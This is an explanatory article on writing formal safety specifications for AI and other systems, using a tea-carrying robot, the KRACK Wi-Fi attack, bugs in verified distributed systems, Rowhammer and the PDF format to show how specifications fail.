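# Writing Formal Safety Specifications for Open-Ended AI Tasks

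## What a formal safety specification is

A formal safety specification is a mathematical statement of what a system must not do, precise enough for a machine to check. The idea comes from formal methods, the part of computer science that tries to prove that programs and machines behave correctly. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write such statements, for example that a drone must stay inside a given region or that a robot's chance of collision must stay under a given figure. For AI systems that act in the open world, the things to forbid are vaguer (harm to people, unwanted side effects, loss of human control), and it is an open question whether anyone can state them this way.

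Proof is attractive because it covers every case its mathematics describes, while testing covers only the cases somebody tried. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT, whose precautions users got around within a day of its release, despite months of testing.

### A robot that carries tea

Suppose a robot carries hot tea past people in a care home. Its written rule is that it must never scald anyone. A nurse could apply that rule as it stands because she already knows what a scald is and can judge unusual cases as they come up, but a machine needs more than the wording.

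A formal safety specification first needs a predicate, a basic statement that is either true or false of any given state of the world. For example, the predicate `scald` could be true whenever liquid above, say, 55 °C touches someone's skin. The sentence that ties the symbol to the world is informal. Requirements engineers call it a "designation", a term that University of Waterloo's *Terminology* takes from a 1997 paper by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. A formal proof can't show that the designation covers the right cases. This one excludes steam that burns a hand and tea at 54 °C that soaks a baby's blanket.

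With the predicate in hand, the rule fits into temporal logic, a language for statements about what always, never or eventually happens over time. `G` stands for "always", `F` for "eventually" and `¬` for "not":

`G ¬scald`

The specification requires `scald` to be false at every moment of every run of the system. To check this, a verifier (the procedure that checks a system against a specification) needs a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's actions change its surroundings. Here the model can be a set of states, each labelled with the predicates true in it, with an arrow for every step that could lead from one state to another. The robot fails if the verifier finds any path that ends in a scald, however unlikely, so the model needs no probabilities, but it does need to be complete. If it has no arrow for a toddler coming out from under a table, the proof assumes that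 this can't happen. But people can also lurch into the cup at any moment, and if the model allows for that, no robot with an open cup passes.

The usual way out is to bound the probability. In the notation of PRISM's *The P operator*, a manual page for a program that checks such formulas, the rule becomes:

`P<=0.0001 [ F<=36000 scald ]`

If a step of the model lasts a tenth of a second, this limits the chance of a scald in an hour's work to 1 in 10,000. The time limit matters because the risk accumulates. If a robot just meets this bound every hour, and each hour is independent of the others, it has about a 63 percent chance of scalding somebody within 10,000 hours, and the chance approaches one as the hours increase.

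This version needs a far more detailed world model, including how often the grip slips, the camera misses a person, or a resident steps backwards without looking. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) surveys twenty-five years of such models and describes variants for unreliable sensors and human behaviour, including a model of how diabetes patients use insulin pumps, learnt from clinical data. The numbers may exist for a hardware part, but for residents in a corridor they mostly have to come from guesswork or observation. A modeller can instead list what a person might do without saying how likely each action is. PRISM then requires the bound to hold for every way of settling those open choices, and Dalrymple and colleagues recommend much the same treatment for people. This avoids inventing probabilities, but the bound must then hold even in the worst case,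 which again includes the visitor who lurches into the cup.

Errors in the model quickly weaken the guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if a rule is proved over *n* steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the rule holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, the lower bound over the tea robot's 36,000 steps is about 96.5 percent. The remaining 3.5 percent is about 350 times the scalding risk that the formula allows. This is a worst case, because most modelling errors would not end in a scald, but it shows that the uncertainty comes mainly from the model.

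### Two meanings of "safety"

In formal methods "safety property" has a strict meaning, which Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of runs. A property *P* is a safety property if every run σ that violates it does so irremediably at some identifiable point:

σ ∉ P ⇒ there is an i such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ P

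where σᵢ is the first *i* states of the run. `G ¬scald` qualifies. Once the tea has landed on somebody, nothing that happens later repairs the run, and a log that stops at that moment is all the evidence anyone needs. "The tea eventually arrives" does not qualify, because however long the resident has waited, the tea might still come. Alpern and Schneider call that kind of property liveness, and prove that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. (Add a deadline and the delivery rule turns into a safety property, since at minute eleven a ten-minute promise is broken for good.)

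The probability bound falls outside this scheme because it describes the whole population of runs, and no single run can violate it. A robot that meets the bound will occasionally scald someone, and a dangerous robot will run for many hours without incident. People who write about AI use "safety" even more loosely. Dalrymple and colleagues use it to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form, and their examples include a requirement that a system be truthful.

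### Checking the rule and choosing the rule

Verification checks that a system meets its specification, while validation checks that the specification matches what people wanted. For the tea robot, verification is a computation over the model. Validation would involve going through cases that the formula permits, using the accident book and the nurses' help, and asking whether anyone would call them a scald.

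Proof helps only with the first. Smith (1985) made this point in *The Limits of Correctness*, a paper for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war. According to Ladkin's summary, Smith argued that designers build a program on a model of the problem, and that mathematical verification does not address how that model relates to the real world. Nancy Leveson, in a 2020 column that the blogger egdaylight quotes, wrote that verification can show "only the consistency of two formal models" and that virtually all software accidents stem from unsafe requirements. If she is right about the accidents, the hard part is validation, and better provers will not remove that difficulty.

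In requirements engineering, *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a requirement as a condition on the environment, and a specification as a restricted form of requirement that a programmer can implement without knowing anything further about that environment. For example, "Nobody gets scalded" is a requirement, and "Keep the cup below 0.2 metres per second whenever the range sensor reads under one metre" is a specification. Concluding that the specification satisfies the requirement takes assumptions about tea and people. Writers on AI use "specification" for both kinds of statement, which is convenient but can hide those assumptions.

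A specification also differs from a reward function, the numerical score that many AI systems learn to maximise. If a robot gains 1 point for each cup delivered and loses 100 for each scald, delivering a cup raises its expected score whenever the chance of a scald is below 1 percent. A larger penalty lowers that threshold, but enough deliveries can still outweigh a scald, whereas `G ¬scald` forbids scalds no matter how many cups the robot delivers. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, reward functions also typically cannot express temporal and counterfactual conditions. They count reward functions with a fixed maximum as a special case of specifications and exclude those without one.

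### What makes a task open-ended

A competent engineer could do everything described so far for one cup and one corridor with its doors, beds and residents. But in an open-ended task, such as running a household or doing errands online, nobody can list in advance the situations an assistant will meet, so nobody could finish drawing a map with an arrow for every possible step.

An open-ended task also lacks a clear boundary between the system and its environment. The tea robot ends at its gripper. A software agent with an email account and a budget could pay a courier to bring the tea, and whether the courier's spill counts as the agent's depends on where someone chose to draw the boundary.

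A specification also needs a vocabulary for outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm can depend on facts far removed from the conversation, so the formula needs a very detailed world model. One could instead forbid advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful, but then the verifier needs a reliable way to extract beliefs from a black box. People also disagree about edge cases of "harm", even under proposals that define it by comparison with what would otherwise have happened. The same paper sketches a specification for household robots that includes "ensuring no harm comes to humans", but it gives no formula for the example. The highest level on the paper's scale of specifications is one that encodes everything humans might want in every context, which nobody is close to writing.

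Writing a specification is easier than it sounds because a rule about the whole robot need not mention camera images. Nobody has a formula for "recognises a person in a camera image", but `scald` is a predicate about tea and skin, and the vision software matters only through its effect on them. Dalrymple and colleagues take this point from earlier work on self-driving cars.

### Why prohibitions look easier, and how they fail

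One appealing approach is to specify only what an assistant must never do, without describing what a good assistant does. A system can satisfy a prohibition completely. For example, a day without a scald fully satisfies a rule against scalding residents that day, whereas a system told to "make the residents happy" could always do more. Dalrymple and colleagues insist that a specification be fully satisfiable because this relieves the pressure to optimise.

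A prohibition can also be conservative, meaning that it forbids more than the real harm, so meeting it is sufficient for safety but not necessary. For example, someone who writes the rule "Never bring a hot cup within a metre of a person" doesn't have to define a burn. The rule may forbid many harmless actions, but those errors don't hurt anyone.

It also means that nobody gets tea. Something similar happens to robots that move among people. One family of navigation methods balances attraction towards the goal against repulsion from nearby humans, and *Tangles* (2025) reports that robots using these methods can become stuck and indecisive in crowded spaces. That paper also quotes a less crude definition of physical safety, the absence of unintentional or unwanted contact, but a range sensor can't detect whether contact is unwanted.

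The other failure, which is harder to notice, is a specification that holds vacuously, meaning for a trivial reason, such as when the situation it covers never arises in the model. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) gives the example of a rule that an acknowledgement must follow every request, which any system satisfies if no request ever comes. It cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported in 1997 that typically 20 percent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always pointed to a real problem somewhere. These findings come from chip design, where, unlike in open-ended tasks, the list of signals is fixed.

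One rule for the tea robot, `G (near → slow)`, requires the cup to move slowly whenever a person is near. If the modelled corridor has no people in it, the rule passes. The standard test for this problem replaces part of the formula with something that should fail, such as `false`, and runs the check again. If `G (near → false)` also passes, the cup's speed did not affect the result. Commercial model checkers now run this test routinely, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), while the hand-written checks that developers put around AI agents have no equivalent.

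The swap does not catch everything. `G ¬scald` has no "whenever" clause, so the test raises no alarm, even though a robot that never leaves its cupboard satisfies the formula. Catching that requires a companion goal, such as `F delivered`. It also helps to compute the highest probability of a scald under any behaviour, which PRISM supports. If the result is zero, the model cannot represent the danger, and a proof of safety in it is worthless.

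### Proxies and Goodhart's law

Sensors can detect a scald only after it happens, so designers write rules about proxies, which are measurable quantities that stand in for the harm itself. In one example, *ANNIE* (2025), a paper on robot safety, treats handing over a cup of hot tea as unsafe when the arm moves the cup faster than a threshold. For hazardous tools, it requires a safe distance from people, following the industrial standard ISO/TS 15066.

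Goodhart's law, which goes back to a 1975 paper by the economist Charles Goodhart, is the informal principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Among the ordinary movements of a robot carrying tea, slow ones spill less, so speed is a fair guide to risk. But a planner that maximises deliveries under a speed limit searches through all movements, including a slow approach with a cup full to the brim, or a slow release onto the arm of an occupied chair. Some of these score well because the limit restricts speed rather than danger, and a more powerful search finds more of them.

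Making the rule fully satisfiable only partly solves this. Once the cup is under the limit, the rule doesn't reward going slower still, but the delivery goal still rewards speed, so the robot moves right up to the limit. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that a specification may need to be highly accurate if the system under it plans or optimises strongly. This removes part of the appeal of prohibitions. A crude rule is good enough only if it errs on the side of forbidding in every state the planner can reach, and showing that it does again requires the world model.

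### What a proof adds to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to deploy. Dalrymple and colleagues want safety cases to include quantitative guarantees, supported by both tests and theory. A proved specification would supply one step of the argument, by showing that the robot's chance of scalding someone in an hour is at most 1 in 10,000 under this world model. Other evidence has to show that `scald` covers the injuries people care about, that the model fits this building and its residents, that the robot runs the software that was verified, and that the verifier has no bugs. These assumptions make up the trust base, which is everything the proof relies on but does not check. A proof requires the developer to write down the formula and the world model, so a regulator can read both and dispute them line by line.

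## Software that was proved correct and still failed

Programmers have been proving software correct for decades, and some of that software has since failed. Those failures show which parts of a trust base fail in practice. They also occurred in software that is fairly easy to specify. A network protocol, for example, has a fixed list of messages, and its designers can usually agree on what it should do (though nobody has managed that for some systems, such as the PDF file format). If a specification for this kind of software leaves out something important, one for a household robot will probably leave out more.

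### The Wi-Fi handshake

WPA2 is a security protocol that encrypts much of the world's Wi-Fi traffic. When a laptop joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point, usually a router, to set up a fresh encryption key. Both devices already hold a shared secret, such as the Wi-Fi password. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2*, describe this "four-way handshake" as follows:

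1. The access point sends the laptop a nonce, a number that should occur only once.
2. The laptop picks its own nonce, computes the session key from the shared secret and the two nonces, and sends its nonce back.
3. The access point computes the same key and sends a third message, which also contains a key for broadcast traffic.
4. The laptop installs both keys, which means that it can now encrypt with them, and sends a confirmation. The access point then installs the session key too.

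Deriving a key and installing it are therefore separate events. After step 2, the laptop has the session key but doesn't yet encrypt anything with it.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) gave a formal proof that the handshake in 802.11i, the part of the Wi-Fi standard behind WPA2, was secure. It used a logic that lets people prove the parts of a protocol separately and then join the proofs. Sundararajan's lecture slides, *Proving IEEE 802.11i Secure* (2008), describe the assumed attacker, who can read, delete, reorder or invent any message on the network but can't break the cryptography itself. The proof guarantees that, even with this attacker present, only authorised devices can join, devices don't join impostor networks, the other party is really present, and the keys are fresh and secret. The group's own table of results, in Stanford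 Security Lab's *Protocol Composition Logic (PCL)*, lists "authentication, secrecy" for 802.11i.

Authentication here is a claim about the order of events. For TLS, another protocol that the proof covers, Sundararajan's slides give a chain of roughly this shape, where *A* and *B* are the two parties and `<` means "happens before":

Send(A, m₁) < Receive(B, m₁) < Send(B, m₂) < Receive(A, m₂) < …

If *B* finishes the protocol with an honest *A*, then *A* took part, and the two exchanged the same messages in the right order. The proof also holds for various ways of recovering from errors. The slides conclude that 802.11i is secure.

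Before attempting a proof, He and Mitchell had checked the handshake with a model checker and found a way for an attacker to block connections. The standards committee adopted a fix. The model checker had covered only a finite number of states, so He and Mitchell went on to a proof.

Twelve years later, Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens broke WPA2 without guessing anyone's password. Vanhoef was rereading Wi-Fi code from the OpenBSD operating system when he wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran twice. It can run twice because radio links lose messages. If the access point doesn't receive the laptop's confirmation, it sends the third message again, and the laptop reinstalls the same key. An attacker can cause this just by holding back the confirmation, and background noise can cause it without an attacker.

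A second installation does damage because the laptop encrypts each packet using the key together with a packet number, which also serves as a nonce, and installing the key sets that number back to its starting value. In outline, the cipher turns the key and the packet number *n* into a string of bits *Sₙ*, and combines it with the message *p* to give the ciphertext *c* = *p* ⊕ *Sₙ*, where ⊕ is addition of bits without carrying. Suppose the laptop sends *p* before the reset and *p′* after it, with the same number. Then:

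c ⊕ c′ = (p ⊕ Sₙ) ⊕ (p′ ⊕ Sₙ) = p ⊕ p′

The secret part cancels, so anyone who knows *p* can work out *p′* without learning the key. An attacker may know *p* because a lot of network traffic is predictable. With one of WPA2's three encryption modes, the attacker can also forge packets in both directions.

Linux and recent Android devices were affected most severely. The standard suggested erasing the key from memory after it was first installed. On those devices, the second installation then loaded the erased key, which was all zeros.

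Vanhoef and Piessens's attack, called KRACK (for "key reinstallation attack"), is consistent with the 2005 proof. Secrecy and authentication hold throughout, since the attack never reveals the session key and the attacker can't forge handshake messages or impersonate either device during the handshake. But the model behind the proof had no event for installing a key, so nobody could have used it to state that a key must be installed only once.

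The encryption modes had their own security proofs, but Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) explains that those proofs assume nonces never repeat. The handshake should have guaranteed this, but its proof didn't cover it. Vanhoef stresses in his conference slides, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), that nobody had proved the handshake and encryption secure in combination.

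The missing rule is short. Cremers and his co-authors used Tamarin, a program for proving things about security protocols, and they illustrate its notation with a secrecy rule:

∀ user, key, t₁: Installed(user, key)@t₁ ⇒ ¬∃ t₂: K(key)@t₂

If a user installs a key at any time, there is no time at which the attacker knows it. KRACK respects this rule. In the same notation, a rule against reinstallation could be:

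∀ user, key, t₁, t₂: Installed(user, key)@t₁ ∧ Installed(user, key)@t₂ ⇒ t₁ = t₂

A student could write that down once somebody had pointed out the need for it.

*Modelling of 802.11 4-Way handshake attacks and analysis of security properties* uses formal methods to determine whether such attacks are possible because an implementation broke a required property or because the required properties were insufficient. For KRACK, the specification was fairly clearly at fault, since the weakness was in the standard and a device that followed it correctly was likely to be vulnerable.

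The first repairs were also flawed. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures based on informal reasoning, and the standards body adopted a slightly different one. In 2018 the two researchers bypassed both. One of their new attacks used a power-saving sleep mode, which few people would think to include in a security model.

Cremers and colleagues then built the first model detailed enough to show the attacks. It included key installation, retransmission and sleep mode. They also had to weaken the old assumption of perfect cryptography, because repeating a nonce has no consequences in a model where encryption never leaks, and a prover would find nothing wrong. Once they let the attacker exploit repeated nonces, the model reproduced KRACK, and they could prove that certain later countermeasures keep the keys secret and the handshake authentic. This was a real success for formal methods,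 and it gave much better grounds for trusting the repair than anyone had before. But the model came three years after somebody had found the problem by reading code.

### Three verified distributed systems

KRACK is one famous case, and it may have been bad luck. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for failures more systematically in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined three research prototypes of distributed systems, here meaning programs that keep copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. All three had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi aim for linearizability, which means the group of servers behaves like a single machine handling one request at a time. Chapar aims for causal consistency, a weaker guarantee under which, for example, nobody should see a reply without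 being able to see the question.

The researchers read the code and the specifications, wrote test cases, and ran a tool that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced fake errors from the operating system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others. They reported problems to the developers, who confirmed them, with one dispute over whether a gap counted as a bug. The total came to 16:

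| System | Lines of code | Specification | Verification tools | Surrounding software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 34,000 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 54,000 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 20,000 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| All three | 108,000 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

Most of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the thin piece of mostly unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Chapar's algorithm depended on a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, an internet protocol that can lose packets or deliver them twice. In one test, an old update arrived a second time and overwrote a newer one. A client could then read the reply to a request but not the request itself, which causal consistency forbids. Chapar's developers answered, correctly, that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold, but UDP doesn't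 have those properties.

Verdi saved a snapshot of its data to disk every thousand events, but it erased the old snapshot before it had safely written the new one, so a crash in between lost all the data in the snapshot. Another Verdi bug was in code that a tool had generated from the verified part. If one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another server called itself so many times that it ran out of memory and crashed. The function was logically correct, but the proof did not cover its memory use.

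The dispute concerned IronFleet's specification. A client that gets no answer sends its request again, so the servers need to recognise duplicates, or a single click might add two to a counter. IronFleet's code did recognise them, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues switched the feature off by changing seven lines, and the modified program still passed verification. They also proved that the specification allowed one operation on a counter to change it to any value. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that linearizability, as they understood it, didn't require handling each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code saying so.

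This dispute bears directly on validation, because two groups of specialists expected different things from the word "linearizability" even though the formula was precise and a machine had checked the program against it. "Harm" is a much harder word to agree on than "linearizability", and the researchers admit that even this difference in expectations wasn't obvious to them at first.

The tool bugs were cruder. IronFleet's build program checked the verifier's output for errors. If the prover crashed, the build program stopped reading at a line that reported no errors, missed the later message about the crash, and reported success, even for programs that asserted `false`. The IronFleet package included a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover couldn't start. Another bug, in the verifier itself, caused it to report that files had passed when a user interrupted the check halfway.

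The researchers acknowledge that three prototypes and 16 bugs are a small sample. They also concentrated on source code and specifications, so they may have missed faults elsewhere in the trust base. But within the trust base, the bugs they found clustered in a few hundred lines where verified code met everything else. None came from the operating system or the core of the prover, which are far larger.

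### Landing, vacuous rules and memory chips

In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 ran off the end of a wet runway in Warsaw, and two of the 70 people on board died. The aircraft's software allowed the ground spoilers, the panels on the wings that destroy lift after landing, to open only under this condition:

(at least 6.3 tonnes on each main landing gear leg) ∨ (wheels turning faster than 72 knots)

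Reverse thrust required weight on both legs. These were proxies for "the aircraft has landed". The crew expected a crosswind and tilted the plane, so the right leg touched down first and the left leg followed about nine seconds later. Meanwhile the wheels slid on the water instead of spinning up. The plane was on the runway, but the condition was still false. (It had also landed fast and far down the runway, with a tailwind, so the logic was only one of several causes.)

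This was ordinary certified software with no machine-checked proof, but a proof would have passed because the software did what its specification required. The condition was strict because braking in the air can be deadly. In 1991 a Boeing 767 crashed in Thailand after reverse thrust came on in flight, and all 223 people on board died. A strict test for "landed" is conservative about braking in the air, but it increases the risk that a plane on the ground will fail to stop in time. A robot that must freeze whenever a person is near has the same problem if that person needs help getting out of its way.

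The 20 percent figure for vacuous passes in new hardware designs comes from *Efficient Detection of Vacuity in ACTL Formulas*, by Beer and colleagues at IBM (1997). When a rule passes properly, their method also produces an "interesting witness", an example run in which the situation the rule covers arises and the rule holds. This helps engineers with a small part of validation, because they can judge whether the run resembles what they had in mind.

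One of Chapar's example client programs in the Fonseca study contained a vacuous check. The program uploaded a photo and then a post announcing it, and was supposed to check that anyone who saw the post could also see the photo. In simplified form, the check was:

`if post == "Uploaded" then assert post != ""`

The assertion can't fail, because the program reaches it only when the post is there. The programmer had meant to write `photo`, and changing that one word made the check meaningful.

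Rowhammer attacks target the hardware a program runs on. *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim et al., 2014) showed that repeatedly accessing one row of cells in a memory chip can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and change their bits. The errors appeared in 110 of the 129 memory modules tested. The following year, researchers at Google used the effect to make an ordinary program take control of a Linux machine.

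Proofs about programs usually describe memory with a simple law. If *m* is the memory, and a program writes the value *v* at address *a*, then for any other address *b*:

read(write(m, a, v), b) = read(m, b)

Correctness proofs normally assume that writing to one memory location changes no other location, and make the even more basic assumption that reading changes nothing. On a vulnerable chip, both assumptions are false. Inspecting the program won't reveal this, since the program can be flawless. If random bit flips are added to the memory model, hardly any ordinary program satisfies its specification.

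### Five ways for a specification to fail

These cases sort into five kinds of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Missing property | Nobody wrote down a rule that mattered | Reinstalling a Wi-Fi key; duplicate requests in IronFleet |
| Wrong proxy | The formula holds or fails in the wrong real situations | "Landed" at Warsaw |
| False assumption | The model includes the surroundings but describes them wrongly | Chapar's reliable network; Verdi's disk |
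| Vacuous truth | The rule passes without testing anything | Chapar's photo check; new hardware designs at IBM |
| Level below the model | The cause lies in something the model leaves out altogether | Rowhammer; Verdi running out of memory |

The categories can overlap. KRACK counts as a missing property for the handshake proof and a false assumption for the encryption proofs. Verifier bugs don't belong in the table because they can let a bad program through even when the specification is perfect.

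Different checks catch different failures. Tests at the edge of the verified code are good at exposing false assumptions. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit of such tests and related checks that detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, including every shim-layer bug except one in which Verdi ran out of memory. Checking a specification for vacuity is largely automatic.

Missing properties are harder to find. The same toolkit includes a program that makes random changes to a verified system and tries to verify it again. If the damaged version passes, the original code was probably doing something useful that the specification did not require. On three IronFleet functions, the program needed on average 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to find a change that disabled duplicate detection and still passed. This method can only find a missing property if programmers have already built it into the code.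 It would not have found KRACK, because the affected devices had no protection against reinstallation for the program to remove.

Finding wrong proxies takes people who know the subject. A pilot might have objected to the Warsaw condition if someone had asked what happens when a plane lands on one leg of its landing gear on a wet runway. For an open-ended task, it isn't clear whom to ask or which situations to ask about.

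### What proof prevented

Proof is still useful. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months searching the verified systems for bugs, and looked specifically for mistakes in the core protocols, the intricate rules by which the servers reach agreement. They found no mistakes in those protocols. They also reviewed a year of bug reports for four well-known systems without such proofs (LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra). Of 555 reported bugs, 12 were in the core protocols, with at least one in each system. The researchers warn against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are larger, do more and have many more users. Still, the absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is striking, because protocols of this kind are notoriously easy to get wrong.

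They explain that a proof adds redundancy. A verified part can break a proved property only if the programmer makes a mistake and the specification or the verifier has a fault that hides that mistake. The shim layer has no such second check, so a single mistake there is enough to break the property.

Writing a formal model helps even if nobody proves the finished code correct. In *Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, Antithesis estimates that programs based on Raft, the protocol that Verdi implements, would have many orders of magnitude more bugs if programmers started without a formal specification. It also notes that such specifications are rarely complete, and that finished code is only as sound as the assumptions of whoever wrote it, human or language model. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has an interest in making this second point, but the Fonseca results support it.

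The best-known evidence in favour of proof comes from compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang et al., 2011) tested 11 compilers by compiling each of many random programs with several of them and comparing the results, and found more than 325 bugs. One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its translation preserves what a program does. Fonseca and colleagues counted 11 of these bugs in CompCert.

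Of the eleven bugs found in CompCert, those that made it produce wrong code were in parts that the proof didn't cover. The testers found no errors in the proved middle stages after about six years of computing time, while the other compilers all had errors there. They did find one gap in CompCert's model of a processor, which set no limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. CompCert's developers had assumed that the next program in the chain would reject numbers that were too large. In this case it did, and compilation stopped with an error.

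seL4, a small operating system kernel, shows how much a proof can find along the way. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel*, proved that about 8,700 lines of C code match a more abstract description of what the kernel should do. Testing and early use had already exposed 16 defects in the code. The proof exposed another 144. In a later programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, hired attackers received control of one part of the software on an unmanned helicopter, and they couldn't break out of it into the rest of the system, which seL4 kept separate. The proof took about 20 person-years, and it assumed, among other things, that the hardware works as described, which a vulnerable memory chip does not.

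CompCert and seL4 also had the advantage that people could define correct behaviour before the proof began, in a mathematical form much simpler than the software itself. CompCert's developers could compare each compiled program with the meaning of its source code, and the seL4 team could compare their C code with a simpler description of the same kernel. A robot that must not harm anyone has no equivalent description to check against.

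## The PDF format, and AI systems that write specifications

CompCert and seL4 each had a clear definition of correct behaviour, and PDF seems like it should have one too. Adobe published the first version in 1993, an industry body called the PDF Association maintains a detailed standard, and almost any computer or phone can open the files. Galois, an American formal methods company, spent several years trying to write a formal specification of the format. DARPA paid for the work through SafeDocs, a programme to help computers detect invalid or malicious documents. According to the PDF Association's *DARPA's SafeDocs initiative*, the plan was to work out what syntax real files use, including errors that programs deliberately accept, then find a simpler subset that keeps the format's essential functions, and build software around it.

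### Files that nobody could call good or bad

Programmers often define a file format with a grammar, which describes a file piece by piece from beginning to end. But a PDF reader normally starts at the end of the file, where it finds the position of a table that lists the location of each page, font and picture. Galois' *Building DaeDaLus and ICARUS* explains that simple grammars are hard to improve on for the formats they fit, but can't describe PDF. So Galois built DaeDaLus, a language for describing complicated formats. A tool turns each description into a parser, a program that converts raw bytes into structured data.

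That settled the notation, but the files were a bigger problem. Many PDFs break the standard. When one doesn't open, users tend to blame the PDF reader rather than the program that made the file, so every reader tries to repair broken files. Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay that grew out of a 2024 talk, reports that each reader does this slightly differently, and that two readers can interpret the same file in two ways.

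Let Rᵢ(f) be the document that reader i shows for the file f. A specification D that describes existing readers must satisfy D(f) = Rᵢ(f) for every i. If R₁(f) ≠ R₂(f) for even one file, no such D exists. The specification could instead allow the output of any existing reader, but then a contract might show one price to the buyer and another to the seller, and both readers would be correct.

It could also be conservative and accept only the files that follow the standard closely, but such a strict specification would reject a large share of the documents that people use. In a large collection of PDFs, Galois could confidently call some files good and some malicious, but it could not confidently classify the majority.

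Even the standard was ambiguous in places. One rule, about images stored directly among a page's drawing instructions, had been unclear since 1993. Galois' *Modern formats, in brief* reports that this ambiguity causes different viewers to show completely different graphics.

Galois is proud of the project but says plainly that its formal specification neither describes what real PDF readers do nor defines what they should do. Nobody knows how to turn it into one that people would accept.

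The project did produce good software, though. Diatchki, Winwood and colleagues report in *Daedalus* that they described 20 formats in the language and worked with the PDF Association on a reference parser for PDF. A red team attacked several PDF parsers and found defects in all of them except the reference parser. Attackers can look for crashes and memory errors without deciding what a malformed file means, so a parser can do well in such an exercise even if the format remains undefined.

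### The claim that proof is merely expensive

Galois argues from this experience that the difficult part of verification is writing the specification. In its thought experiment, aliens will spare humanity only in return for a formally verified copy of GCC, a very large C compiler, within a year. With enough money and mathematicians, people could probably do it, since CompCert shows how. If the aliens ask for a verified web browser instead, nobody knows what the mathematicians would have to prove. Given a good specification, proof is "not difficult, merely expensive", but Galois doubts that a precise and coherent specification is possible for most systems.

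The most useful specifications, in its experience, tend to have five marks:

- They are mathematically clean, so fairly simple mathematics can express them.
- They are easy to reason about, and people or tools can use them to understand the system.
- They are encapsulated. The system has a clear boundary, and the specification describes what happens there.
- Designers and users broadly agree that the system should match them.
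- They are stable, so a small change to the system doesn't require a new specification.

Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels fit this description, and they are also the success stories of formal verification. PDF fails mostly on agreement, since a parser is easy to specify only once somebody has settled the format. A household robot has trouble with both agreement and encapsulation, because its actions affect everyone in the house.

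Galois adds that most systems have too many specifications. They have manuals, slides, tests and regulations, all incomplete and none matching the others. Clients have given the company anything from a two-slide presentation to 7,000 pages of prose. When its engineers found that a system contradicted its documents, the client would say that the difference didn't matter, or that they had changed that part six months earlier. When the engineers asked whether the system should allow some behaviour, the client often hadn't thought about it.

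The claim about proof is a little too strong. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, collected 161 small programming tasks to test AI systems. One asks for a function that works with the sequence you get by starting with any positive whole number, halving it if it's even, tripling it and adding one if it's odd, and repeating. The Collatz conjecture is that this always leads to 1, but nobody has proved it. The task's specification is short and clear, but Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), who checked the whole collection in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found that proving any program correct for it essentially requires proving the conjecture. Ordinary software seldom runs into open problems in mathematics, so this exception doesn't weaken the argument much.

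A more serious gap is that none of the five marks concerns whether the specification covers everything that matters. The Wi-Fi handshake's specification did well on all five but had no rule against installing a key twice. Galois limits its claim to "good-quality" specifications, but nobody could tell that this one wasn't good enough until somebody found the attack.

The other half of the claim, that specifications don't exist, applies only to complete ones. Nobody can specify a whole browser, but a programmer can require that it never use memory it has already released. The compiler for the programming language Rust enforces rules of this kind whatever the program is for, and Galois itself gives Rust as an example of a simple, useful specification. Safety rules for a robot are prohibitions too, but people don't agree on what harm is the way programmers agree on what a memory error is. Galois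 also concedes that today's easy cases became easy through half a century of work on specification tools, so more cases may become easy.

### From a sentence to a formula

In the essay, Galois expects AI to make proofs easy to produce. It predicts that people will then verify every compiler and microkernel and get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." The obvious reply is that language models such as Claude can write the specifications too.

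For a short program, this works roughly as follows. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the element at position *k* from a list *s*. A model receives that request in English, along with the function's name and the types of its inputs and output. It then writes two formulas. The precondition says which inputs the function must handle:

k < |s|

The postcondition says how the result *r* must relate to the input:

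|r| = |s| − 1
r[i] = s[i] for every i < k
r[i] = s[i + 1] for every i from k to |r| − 1

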